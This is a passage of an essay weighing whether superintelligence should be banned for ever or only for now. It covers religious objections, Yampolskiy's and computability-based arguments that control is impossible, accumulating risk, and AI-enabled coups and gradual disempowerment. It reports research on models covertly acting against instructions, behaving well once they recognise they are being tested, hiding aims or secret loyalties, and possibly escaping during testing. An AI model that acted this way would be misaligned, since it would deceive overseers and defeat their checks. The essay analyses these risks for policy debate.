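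Legislators would find Kingsnorth's argument hard to use. His reasons count against chatbots and smartphones as well as superintelligence, whereas most advocates of a ban want to keep tool AI. He speaks for himself, not for the Orthodox churches. A reader who does not believe in demonic powers can still accept much of his criticism of the Machine, but would need another reason to treat superintelligence as worse than earlier inventions.

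### Making the machine and misusing it

Believers use a few theological arguments, most of which are clearer as objections to a way of treating superintelligence than as objections to building it.

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. Theologians disagree about what this means. If the image is reason, a machine that reasoned better than any person would seem to be a better image of God, a conclusion most believers would reject. If it is a relationship with God, no machine can damage it. If it is the task of governing the earth on God's behalf, people who handed that task to a machine would be giving away something they only hold in trust. All three readings give believers reason to protest when somebody calls human beings obsolete, but none forbids building a very clever machine.

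The argument from idolatry begins with the belief that people owe worship and complete trust to God alone. A superintelligence would answer almost any question and might provide almost anything people needed. They would come to trust it as they should trust God, and it would become an idol. The Vatican document "Antiqua et Nova" adds that AI could be more seductive than older idols, which in the words of the psalm "have mouths but do not speak". It also says that anyone who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity.

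Idolatry lies in how people treat a thing, however, and there may be nothing wrong with the thing itself. In the Hebrew Bible, Moses makes a bronze serpent at God's command to heal people of snakebites. Centuries later, King Hezekiah smashes it because people have begun burning incense to it. A believer could follow Hezekiah's example and destroy a superintelligence once people started to worship it, if that was still possible. To forbid building one, she also has to predict that people will worship it and that it will then be too late to destroy it. The prediction is plausible enough, since the engineer Anthony Levandowski has already founded a church devoted to a godhead based on AI.

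In the story of Babel, people who share one language start building a tower to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves. God sees that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, so he confuses their language and scatters them. If the story is about pride, the builders were wrong because of their motives, and a laboratory whose only aim was to cure cancer might be innocent. Leo XIV reads it roughly this way when he contrasts a new Babel, where power, efficiency and control obscure the human person, with a civilization that uses technology to develop every person.

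In the Babel story, though, God stops the project rather than just asking the builders to be humbler. A "never" advocate can take this to mean that some undertakings are too large for human beings, whatever their motives. But nothing in Genesis forbids building another tower. The story is also an awkward precedent for a worldwide ban, since God is alarmed that all of humanity has united behind a single plan.

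The religious argument that comes closest to forbidding superintelligence itself is that some powers belong to God, and a person who takes one does wrong even if nobody suffers. In Eden, the serpent tempts Eve with the promise that she will be like God. If making a mind is one of God's powers, people must never do it, and no amount of safety research would make it permissible.

In a medieval Jewish story, the prophet Jeremiah and his companion make a man out of earth and write "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scratches out a letter, so that the words read "God is dead", and explains that people who see such creatures will honour their makers and forget God. Jeremiah unmakes him and concludes that people should study these matters to appreciate the Creator's power but should never put them into practice. Applied to superintelligence, his conclusion would allow theoretical study but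 permanently forbid building it.

Other Jewish texts are more permissive. The Talmud describes two rabbis who use mystical knowledge to create a calf every Friday and then eat it, and it classes this as permitted. Islamic tradition has a similar tension. In one hadith, a report of Muhammad's words, God asks who does greater wrong than someone who tries to create as God does. Jurists have mostly applied this to statues and pictures of living things, and a computer program is very different from either. In the Qur'an, Jesus makes a bird from clay and it comes alive, but only with God's permission.

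Anyone who relies on this argument has to say where the limit lies. Lord Tarassenko pointed out in the Lords debate that AlphaFold is already superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, and hardly anyone calls it blasphemous. A machine that outperformed every person at everything would still be finite and, by most believers' standards, no closer to God than a simpler machine is, so general superhuman ability also seems a doubtful place to draw the line. The argument is stronger if the offence is to create a being with a will of its own. It would then not apply to an obedient machine that designs medicines, unless obedience on that scale also needs a will.

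Stewardship gives a believer a better argument for "not yet". God has put people in charge of the earth and will ask them to account for it, so they may use tools and employ helpers but may not abandon the job. Similarly, in the Qur'an, God appoints human beings as his deputies on earth, and they accept a trust that the heavens and the mountains refused. A steward would betray that trust if she released something she could not control, but she might be doing her job well if she built a machine that she could direct and stop. The parable of the talents supports building such a machine, because the master punishes the servant who buried his money to keep it safe.

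### Religious reasons to build

Many Jews and Christians think that people share in God's work when they make things. Leo XIV wrote in November 2025 that technological innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". He was encouraging AI developers, and asked them to make technology that reflects the Creator's design, "intelligent, relational, and guided by love", as Diocese of Hallam's *Pope Leo* quotes him. The Bishop of Hereford wants developers to wait until they can put love into machines, whereas Leo wants love to guide the people building them now.

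This counts against the idea that making a powerful new thing in itself intrudes on God's territory, and a "never" advocate would have to explain why superintelligence is an exception. It doesn't justify every invention, since designing weapons is creative too.

Religious people also have a duty to heal. Jesus cures the sick, and in the Qur'an saving one life is like saving all humanity. Jewish law allows a Jew to break nearly any commandment to save a life, including the Sabbath, but not to commit murder, sexual immorality or idolatry. The promise of cures therefore could not excuse building superintelligence if that were idolatry, but it would weigh heavily if building it were only imprudent.

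In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Yechezkel Landau considered whether doctors could dissect a body to learn how to treat a disease. He ruled that the duty to save life could justify it only if a patient at hand might benefit, not for the sake of possible future patients. By his standard, cures that a superintelligence might find some day would not override a prohibition. But millions of people already have diseases that it might cure, and a modern rabbi could argue that they are patients at hand.

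### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, has made a religious argument against stopping technology. He presented it in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and newspapers published leaked extracts. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before its end. Thiel imagines such a person rising today by talking constantly about nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI. Frightened people would accept a world government that promised peace and safety, and that government would become a tyranny with no outside power left to resist it. He said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

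Apart from the theology, much of this argument is Dean Ball's fear of a global cartel. It raises a fair question about enforcement, because a ban on superintelligence would need worldwide inspections for as long as it lasted. If those inspections led to tyranny, a permanent ban would be worse than a temporary one, but even a "not yet" ban might last long enough for a tyrant to take over.

Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from international rules to world government. Lord Hunt, who opened the Lords debate, pointed out that over 98% of the world's nations have ratified agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors enforce that convention without a world government. Thiel could answer that chips and software are harder to police than nerve gas. That may be true, but it is a practical claim, which he would have to support with evidence about policing rather than about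 the Antichrist.

Thiel's theology doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence. Christians who fear a deceiver with power over the whole world could just as easily worry about the first company to build it. In Revelation, people worship an image given the power to speak. Pastor Hutchinson starts from Revelation, as Thiel does, but warns his congregation against AI.

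## The argument that superintelligence can never be made safe

People with no religious or humanist objection to superintelligence may still oppose ever building it because they think it can't be made safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known advocate of this view. "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He compared controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, saying its makers would have to build a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter how much it improves itself or who hacks it.

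Yampolskiy would still allow tool AI, even a system that beat every human scientist at one task, such as predicting how proteins fold. He has put the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction above 99%. He uses that figure to express his belief that control is impossible, not to report a measurement, much as a physicist might put the chance of perpetual motion at zero.

### Yampolskiy's case

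Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, objected that researchers were trying to control superintelligence without having shown that the problem could be solved. He illustrated four kinds of control with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that she wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym because it judges that she would benefit from exercise.

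A superintelligence under explicit control would carry out dangerous orders, including those of malicious people. Under delegated control, no human would be in charge. Yampolskiy thinks the two kinds of control in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. His term "uncontrollable" therefore covers a superintelligence that looks after people as well as one that kills them. He compares people under the first kind to babies, whose parents look after them but do not take orders from them. Some "not yet" advocates might accept that arrangement, and Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose it.

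Two of Yampolskiy's arguments take the form of proofs. In one, somebody gives an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it has disobeyed, so no AI can carry out every possible order. This is true but fairly unimportant for safety. A soldier given that order would ask what the officer meant, and an AI that did the same would threaten nobody. People mainly need to be able to correct or stop the system, and the paradox does not show that they can't.

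According to the other proof, nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But we can know that a chess program's next move will be legal without knowing the move, because the programmers built in the rules. Safety requires this kind of prediction, about what a system will never do. The proof does not rule that out, though nobody knows how to state "do not harm people" as exactly as the rules of chess.

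The rest of the case is less formal and more persuasive. A general system can fail in an unlimited number of ways, and its defenders must prevent all of them, while an attacker needs to find only one. A device intelligent enough to control a superintelligence would need its own controller, and so on. Yampolskiy also finds no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely.

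These are good reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that control is impossible. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century. Nobody has found a comparable law that prevents weaker minds from controlling stronger ones. Yampolskiy's claim also covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, think the problem is solvable in principle.

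Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says control is possible. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to let a company take the risk, but the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* goes too far when it cites his work as the reason "we now know" there is no solution.

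### The computability argument

A stricter kind of impossibility result comes from the theory of what computers can calculate. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

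Suppose that somebody had a perfect harm-checker, which could take any program and input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people. She could then use it to solve the halting problem. She takes any program T with input I, and writes a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and afterwards does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. So

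the new program harms people ⇔ T stops on input I,

and the harm-checker's answer would tell her whether T stops. Since Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, a perfect harm-checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because it could run any program at all.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works on every program, and engineers need to verify only the one they intend to run. No general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop, but a program that prints the numbers from one to ten clearly will. Engineers can also use a checker that approves a program only if it can prove the program harmless. It would reject many harmless programs, but this would not matter much if it approved a useful one.

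Yampolskiy notes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have verified restricted kinds of software, such as programs for scheduling trains. They also point out that people run billions of ordinary programs without proof that a phone app will not start a nuclear war.

They answer that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would have to take in the state of the whole world to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. This makes verification much harder, but the theorem does not prove it impossible. Engineers can limit what a very general program does. For example, they can ensure that it stops by shutting it down after a fixed number of steps.

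Harm is much harder to define than stopping. A cure for a disease and a recipe for a poison may both be a page of chemistry. Developers also train today's AI as enormous networks of numbers and then study what the networks do, rather than writing it line by line in a form that anyone could check. Russell argues in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that provably beneficial systems are the only option. Building them would probably require developers to work quite differently. The computability result does not rule out Russell's plan, but nobody has yet produced a design for superintelligence that engineers could prove beneficial.

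### Machines that maintain themselves

Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that even a superintelligence with good intentions would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Ellen set out the argument in a 2023 essay, "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?", and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) summarises it in nine steps.

The argument is about machinery that no longer needs people and that includes the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply its parts. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to make new ones, and its software keeps learning. Both kinds of change have side effects that no controller can fully foresee. Some changed parts will happen to create conditions that help parts like them last longer and multiply, so natural selection will make them more common, whatever goals the designers had.

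The conditions that suit machines do not suit people. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen gives temperature as an example. Human bodies always need something close to room temperature, whereas hardware needs extreme heat to be made and then tolerates a much wider range. Self-maintaining machinery would gradually change the planet to meet its own needs, and people would die as a side effect. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

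Ellen argues that an aligned superintelligence that tried to correct the drift could remove only the harmful variants it detected. The undetectable ones would spread, much as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen adds that evolution acts through every physical interaction between the parts and their surroundings, while a control program acts only through what it computes.

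The whole argument depends on Petillo's fifth step, that the control needed to stop the drift is greater than any system could ever have. Petillo does not try to prove this, but offers a comparison to make it plausible. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit each other, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. Petillo suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence could not control its effects.

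But control does not require long-range prediction. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits a point in space where small errors grow in this way, and engineers keep it there by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that people can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts if each part fails rarely enough. These examples show that small errors need not add up to a disaster, so the fifth step needs its own proof. They do not settle the matter, because both involve errors that engineers know how to look for, and Ellen is worried about side effects that nobody is measuring.

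In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich criticise a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who expects natural selection to give AI systems a drive for self-preservation and power. They reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wolves evolved by competing to survive, but people bred dogs to be friendly, and they think AI developers are more like dog breeders. The dispute has continued in a leading scientific journal, according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability. Viktor Müller and colleagues warned in April 2026 about AI that copies itself and evolves, and Boudry answered in July that AI was "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat.

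Boudry's reply works well for AI that companies train and select, but less well against Ellen and Landry, who describe machines that no longer depend on a breeder. However, their argument applies only to such machines. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's series of posts, limits the theory to AI that can form "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". A superintelligence that relied on factories run by people would fall outside the theory, at least until it no longer needed them. The argument therefore supports a permanent ban on self-sufficient machinery more directly than one on superintelligence.

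### Risk that accumulates

"If your security system has not failed, just wait longer," Yampolskiy wrote in an earlier paper that he quotes in *On Controllability of AI*. Even a very small yearly chance of disaster becomes a large one if people run the risk for long enough. If the chance is p each year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of disaster is 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over ten thousand years, disaster is almost certain, even if nobody makes a safety test easier or takes a new risk.

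The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes. Suppose instead that it starts ten times higher, at 1%, but halves every year as engineers find and fix faults. The yearly chances are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%, so the total risk over all time is just under 2%.

The total risk of disaster can be high even if the risk falls every year. If the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the yearly chances add up to infinity. Disaster is then certain eventually, although it may take an extraordinarily long time.

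| Yearly chance of disaster | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The argument for "never" therefore needs a reason to think the risk will not keep falling quickly. Flying became much safer because investigators learned from each crash, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Engineers could still learn from smaller failures. Yampolskiy would answer that attackers keep changing, and that a superintelligence does too, so engineers would be studying last year's system while this year's was running.

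A constant yearly chance also poorly describes some kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether a system is flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that engineers have built a system that never fails and a 10% chance that they have built a flawed one, which has a 10% chance of disaster each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, because only the flawed system can fail. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the system is flawed, unless a flawed system would deliberately behave well until it was strong enough not to need to.

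Even a 2% risk may be far too high. It means about 160 million expected deaths, and many "not yet" advocates would refuse it. But they could ask for a lower starting risk, whereas someone who believes the risk never falls has a reason to refuse almost any starting risk.

The same arithmetic applies to a permanent ban. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody will secretly build superintelligence, there is a 63% chance that it will happen within a thousand years. Advocates of "never" therefore have to hope that a ban will become easier to enforce, much as developers have to hope that superintelligence will become safer. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that "not doing things is very easy". This is true of one person, but a permanent ban needs every government and laboratory to refrain from building superintelligence for centuries.

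### Proof and adequate evidence

At most, Yampolskiy's arguments show that nobody can prove a superintelligence perfectly safe. Regulators approve aircraft without such a proof. They ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, usually less than one in a billion flight hours, and they accept calculations and tests as evidence. To conclude that superintelligence can never be made safe, an advocate must also believe that no adequate evidence is possible, or that only certainty is adequate.

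Yampolskiy seems to believe that no risk of extinction is acceptable, however small, since he writes that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is very different from a one-in-ten chance. Mowshowitz would accept a very low risk.

The claim that no adequate evidence is possible is more serious. Testing alone would not provide such evidence. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.1%, testers would have to watch about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. They could run 3,000 copies for one year, but the copies would share the same flaws and might work together. A single failure during the test could also be catastrophic for everyone. Dean Ball objected that nobody can study superintelligence without building much of it, and Yampolskiy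 partly agrees, warning that a system might already be able to escape during testing.

Before anyone built a superintelligence, scientists would therefore need a theory that predicted how it would behave. They do not have such a theory even for current AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an April 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability", that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He did not think this was permanent, and he hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to look inside a model and reliably detect most of its problems.

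Tests of AI behaviour have become harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take hidden actions against its instructions, and that the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model had also become more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result gives little evidence of how it will behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that models were telling tests from real use more often.

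Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere called this a "fragile" opportunity, because new training methods could make the written reasoning less informative or remove it. They recommended that developers try to preserve this opportunity.

None of this shows that adequate evidence is impossible. Yampolskiy exaggerates when he says every report on existing models finds that they failed all the tests, and the o3 result was a real improvement even after allowing for the model's suspicions. But the laboratories' own researchers cannot yet give the kind of evidence the 2025 statement requires.

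Some researchers who think safety is impossible are looking for a theorem that would prove it. *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025) announced a meeting in Louisville that June with Yampolskiy, Landry and the philosopher Anders Sandberg. *Limits to Control*, Ellen's description of the field, lists impossibility theorems among the things the field's researchers aim to discover and verify. A theorem that applied to every usable design, and not just to arbitrary programs, would make the case for "never" much stronger.

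### What would change their minds

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy wrote that the only way to disprove his findings for certain was to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. He could still want a ban after such a proof, because it would not make any actual system safe, but he would have lost his reason for making the ban permanent and would then hold the "not yet" position.

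A working method of control would persuade him too. When his interviewer on The Great Simplification asked whether the companies might secretly have one, he said this would be wonderful and "would solve the whole problem". Unlike McKibben, he does not appear to have a humanist objection that would remain if control were solved. He tells people not to build a replacement for humanity, but he also calls a world of free machine labour one of the best outcomes and expects people without jobs to enjoy themselves much as retired people do.

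Ellen and Landry would need a different finding, because their argument does not depend on the superintelligence having bad goals. Proof that an AI was aligned would not satisfy them if its factories could still slowly poison the air. They would need to see that a self-maintaining system can detect and correct its harmful side effects faster than they build up. Engineers could look for evidence in small automated factories that made their own spare parts, which would be far less dangerous than a superintelligence, although a few decades without drift would not rule out drift over 500 years.

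Those who think no adequate evidence is possible are harder to persuade. The most promising finding would be a theory that predicted how each new generation of AI would fail before anyone built it, and stayed accurate as the systems became more capable. "Not yet" advocates would probably start to trust such a theory after several generations. A sceptic could still say that superintelligence will be the first exception, and nobody could show otherwise without building it.

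## The argument from concentrated power, even if superintelligence is aligned

If Yampolskiy is wrong and a company builds a superintelligence that reliably follows instructions, someone will have to give it those instructions. Some people fear that person as much as an out-of-control machine. Their argument has four steps.

1. An aligned superintelligence does what some person or group intends.
2. It could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, so whoever directs it would no longer need those people.
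3. People can restrain their rulers today largely because rulers need them. They can strike, mutiny, leak documents or withhold taxes. They can also vote, but an election removes a president only if officials and soldiers act on the result.
4. Once a ruler can manage without people's cooperation, they gain nothing by refusing it, and whoever directs the superintelligence can rule as they like.

Solving alignment could make this danger worse. Anyone plotting to seize power with an unreliable AI has to worry that it will disobey or turn on them. Research that made AI reliable would remove that worry, while also meeting the usual safety condition for lifting a ban.

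### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The AI they consider surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can also control robots.

A general who wants to overthrow a government today has to win over other officers, and soldiers often refuse to take part. Robot soldiers might obey one person. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that buys them in a hurry while tension with a rival is rising, not necessarily with anyone planning a coup. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

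An AI could also have a secret loyalty. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to him, and to hide that loyalty. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them was running an army's drones. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though the deception is still basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only use the model from outside did not. Inspectors would therefore need much more access than customers have.

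Even without robots or secret loyalties, a few people might gain power by keeping the best AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

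copies, or from one million to ten billion. The range is enormous, but even the lower figure is comparable to a large country's army, and the copies would work all day and night. A short lead could also matter a great deal. Davidson puts the chance at 40% that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will bring three years' progress in four months.

In their longest example, the head of a government AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. He makes all later AI systems secretly loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a war, he surrounds the White House with combat robots. He seems to think he is preventing something worse, as many people who seize power probably do.

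However, a coup might not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues answer that a coup leader could replace even close allies with AI, and use AI to pursue the same goals indefinitely. Foreign governments could still resist, unless the leader's country was far ahead of theirs.

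It is unclear whether anyone will have such a lead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, but they accept that theft or cheap imitation could increase it. They also think a coup could happen if alignment had failed without anyone noticing, and that the plotters might succeed for a while before their AI took power from them.

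### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, for example, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and that money lets workers influence what companies produce.

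Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil-funded government, which can be less attentive to its citizens.

Norway has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to run hospitals and pay taxes. A country with superintelligence might not need its citizens for either.

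Competition would push companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI, as in Aguirre's story of the chief executive. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, told Mattila in interviews reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that even the apparent winners would lose control. They would get rich by letting AI make their decisions, so AI would also decide how to spend the money. He therefore thinks rule by a few AI owners would probably be temporary.

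People might remain comfortable and have more money than they do now, but little say in anything important. In the paper's worse scenario, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Aligning each AI would not prevent this, because every system could do what its own company or ministry wanted and the overall result could still be one nobody had chosen. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* replied that AI which people could reliably correct would solve the problem. A loyal AI adviser could warn its owner, but a company that slowed down in response would still lose business to a rival that didn't, so the owners would have to act together. Honest AI advisers might help them do that, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

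*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a more political reply, that people will still have the vote and could use it to keep AI out of critical sectors or to license AI-run businesses according to their record. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress, when millions of voters who had lost their jobs might well interrupt it.

These replies are strongest early on, while voters still have other kinds of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to write laws and even to tell them what the law is. A basic income could add to the problem, because people would depend for money on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Voters who want to protect themselves should therefore do so while the state still depends on them.

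### Whose instructions it would follow

In a 2023 forum post, Barten and Meindertsma, who lead the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI, asked whose values an aligned superintelligence would have. They wrote that Sam Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want completely different things from it. They considered democracy the best method so far for combining people's wishes, but said it was unclear whether today's national governments, or any organisation, could control a "godlike AI".

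Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Such an AI would not always do what its owner intended, so the first step of the argument would no longer hold. Companies have begun to write such rules. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who seek to shift power, cites an Anthropic policy against assisting illegitimate concentrations of power. But a president with a loyal legislature can change the law, and in a constitutional crisis each side claims that the law supports it. Whoever trains the AI could also leave the rule out.

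The other protection is to spread control among many parties. Davidson and colleagues would have armies buy AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Companies would share access to their systems' strategic abilities with the public where possible, and otherwise with auditors, legislators from all parties and foreign governments. They would restrict access to military abilities more tightly, under the supervision of several government bodies.

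Spreading powerful AI among many owners would make a coup much harder, but it could speed up the gradual loss of human influence. The owners would compete with one another, and competition is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over decisions to AI.

Another worry about wide access, raised in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), is that superintelligence would help people find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. If thousands of groups had a superintelligence, a single one could cause such a catastrophe. Safeguards in the software might not prevent this. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a freely available model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

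A joint international project, in which several governments build one superintelligence and decide together how to use it, might avoid both the competition and the careless sharing. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could spend more on safety and guard its models better. They would still avoid centralisation unless other risks made it necessary, because no outsider would know enough to check the project's work and every army would depend on one supplier. If governments did centralise, they would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

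They mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions between countries. It gave the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee on nuclear weapons. The precedent isn't encouraging, since Congress cut off most of the cooperation three years later.

A superintelligence would also need a physical site, and the host country could send troops to seize it even if the treaty forbade this. Engineers might reduce this risk by dividing the equipment among several countries so that none could run the system alone. That arrangement would have to last as long as the superintelligence did, and the governments involved would probably be asking the superintelligence for advice during that time.

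### A political condition for lifting the ban

If people could build institutions that shared control safely, the argument from concentrated power would support "not yet". It would add a political condition to the usual ones for lifting a ban, requiring that no person, company or government could direct the superintelligence alone and that several independent bodies could inspect it and shut it down. Ordinary people would also need some power over their rulers that did not depend on their labor being needed.

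The 2025 statement has no condition about concentrated power. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public could welcome the medicines it would produce, even if one chief executive had sole control of it.

The argument supports "never" only if no institution could hold this power safely. An advocate would have to show that superintelligence is too dangerous in a few hands, in many hands, and under any form of joint control. This is plausible for today's institutions, but much harder to believe about every institution people might invent in the next thousand years.

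Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and in eighty years none has used them to conquer the world. This is only partly reassuring about superintelligence, because a government with nuclear weapons still needs its citizens to run the country, while one with superintelligence might not.

Few people openly argue for a permanent ban on this ground. Nielsen comes close, because he thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, and that much alignment research brings dangerous capabilities nearer. If he is right, progress on alignment alone could never justify ending a ban. But he argues against treating alignment as the goal, which doesn't amount to demanding a permanent ban.

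The "not yet" side has more named supporters. Krueger wants to get rid of advanced AI and use the time to settle "all of the technical and social questions to our satisfaction". Barten and Meindertsma would allow development to resume if researchers decisively solved alignment and people also dealt with other problems, including how to combine humanity's different values. They set these conditions even though they doubt that any organisation could control a superintelligence. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* recommends a worldwide moratorium to give people time to work on problems that alignment would leave unsolved, including coups and gradual disempowerment.

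Davidson and colleagues do not ask for a ban. They think countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels if work on them begins early enough. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about gradual disempowerment. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, but they think it is still possible to intervene.

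### Whether enforcing a ban would concentrate power

Dean Ball and Peter Thiel fear that stopping superintelligence would require a dangerously powerful authority. Mattila similarly argued to Krueger that enforcement would give governments extraordinary control over information and private business. Krueger agreed that it would be dangerous for a government to watch what everyone does on every computer, but he thinks a ban could work without that surveillance.

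Developers now train the most advanced models in huge data centres, using chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could visit the data centres and track the chips without reading anybody's messages. Krueger would go further and remove the giant data centres, the recent chips and the advanced manufacturing methods, but leave people their ordinary computers. The inspectors would have to destroy the chips they confiscated, because anyone who stored them would be well placed to build a superintelligence.

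An agency with these powers could abuse them, for example by closing one company's data centre and overlooking another's. But it would employ people, who can leak documents or refuse orders, and it would depend on governments for money and police. Its leaders would face restraints that a ruler with superintelligence could escape, so the objection is fairly weak in the early years of a ban.

It grows stronger with time because developers need less computation each year for the same performance, as Aguirre's figures for image recognition suggest. Davidson and colleagues cite a faster estimate, in which the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $17,000 in ten years, if chip prices stayed the same. One advanced chip already performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which is within the range of estimates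 for a human brain. Inspectors who began with large data centres might eventually need to watch individual machines.

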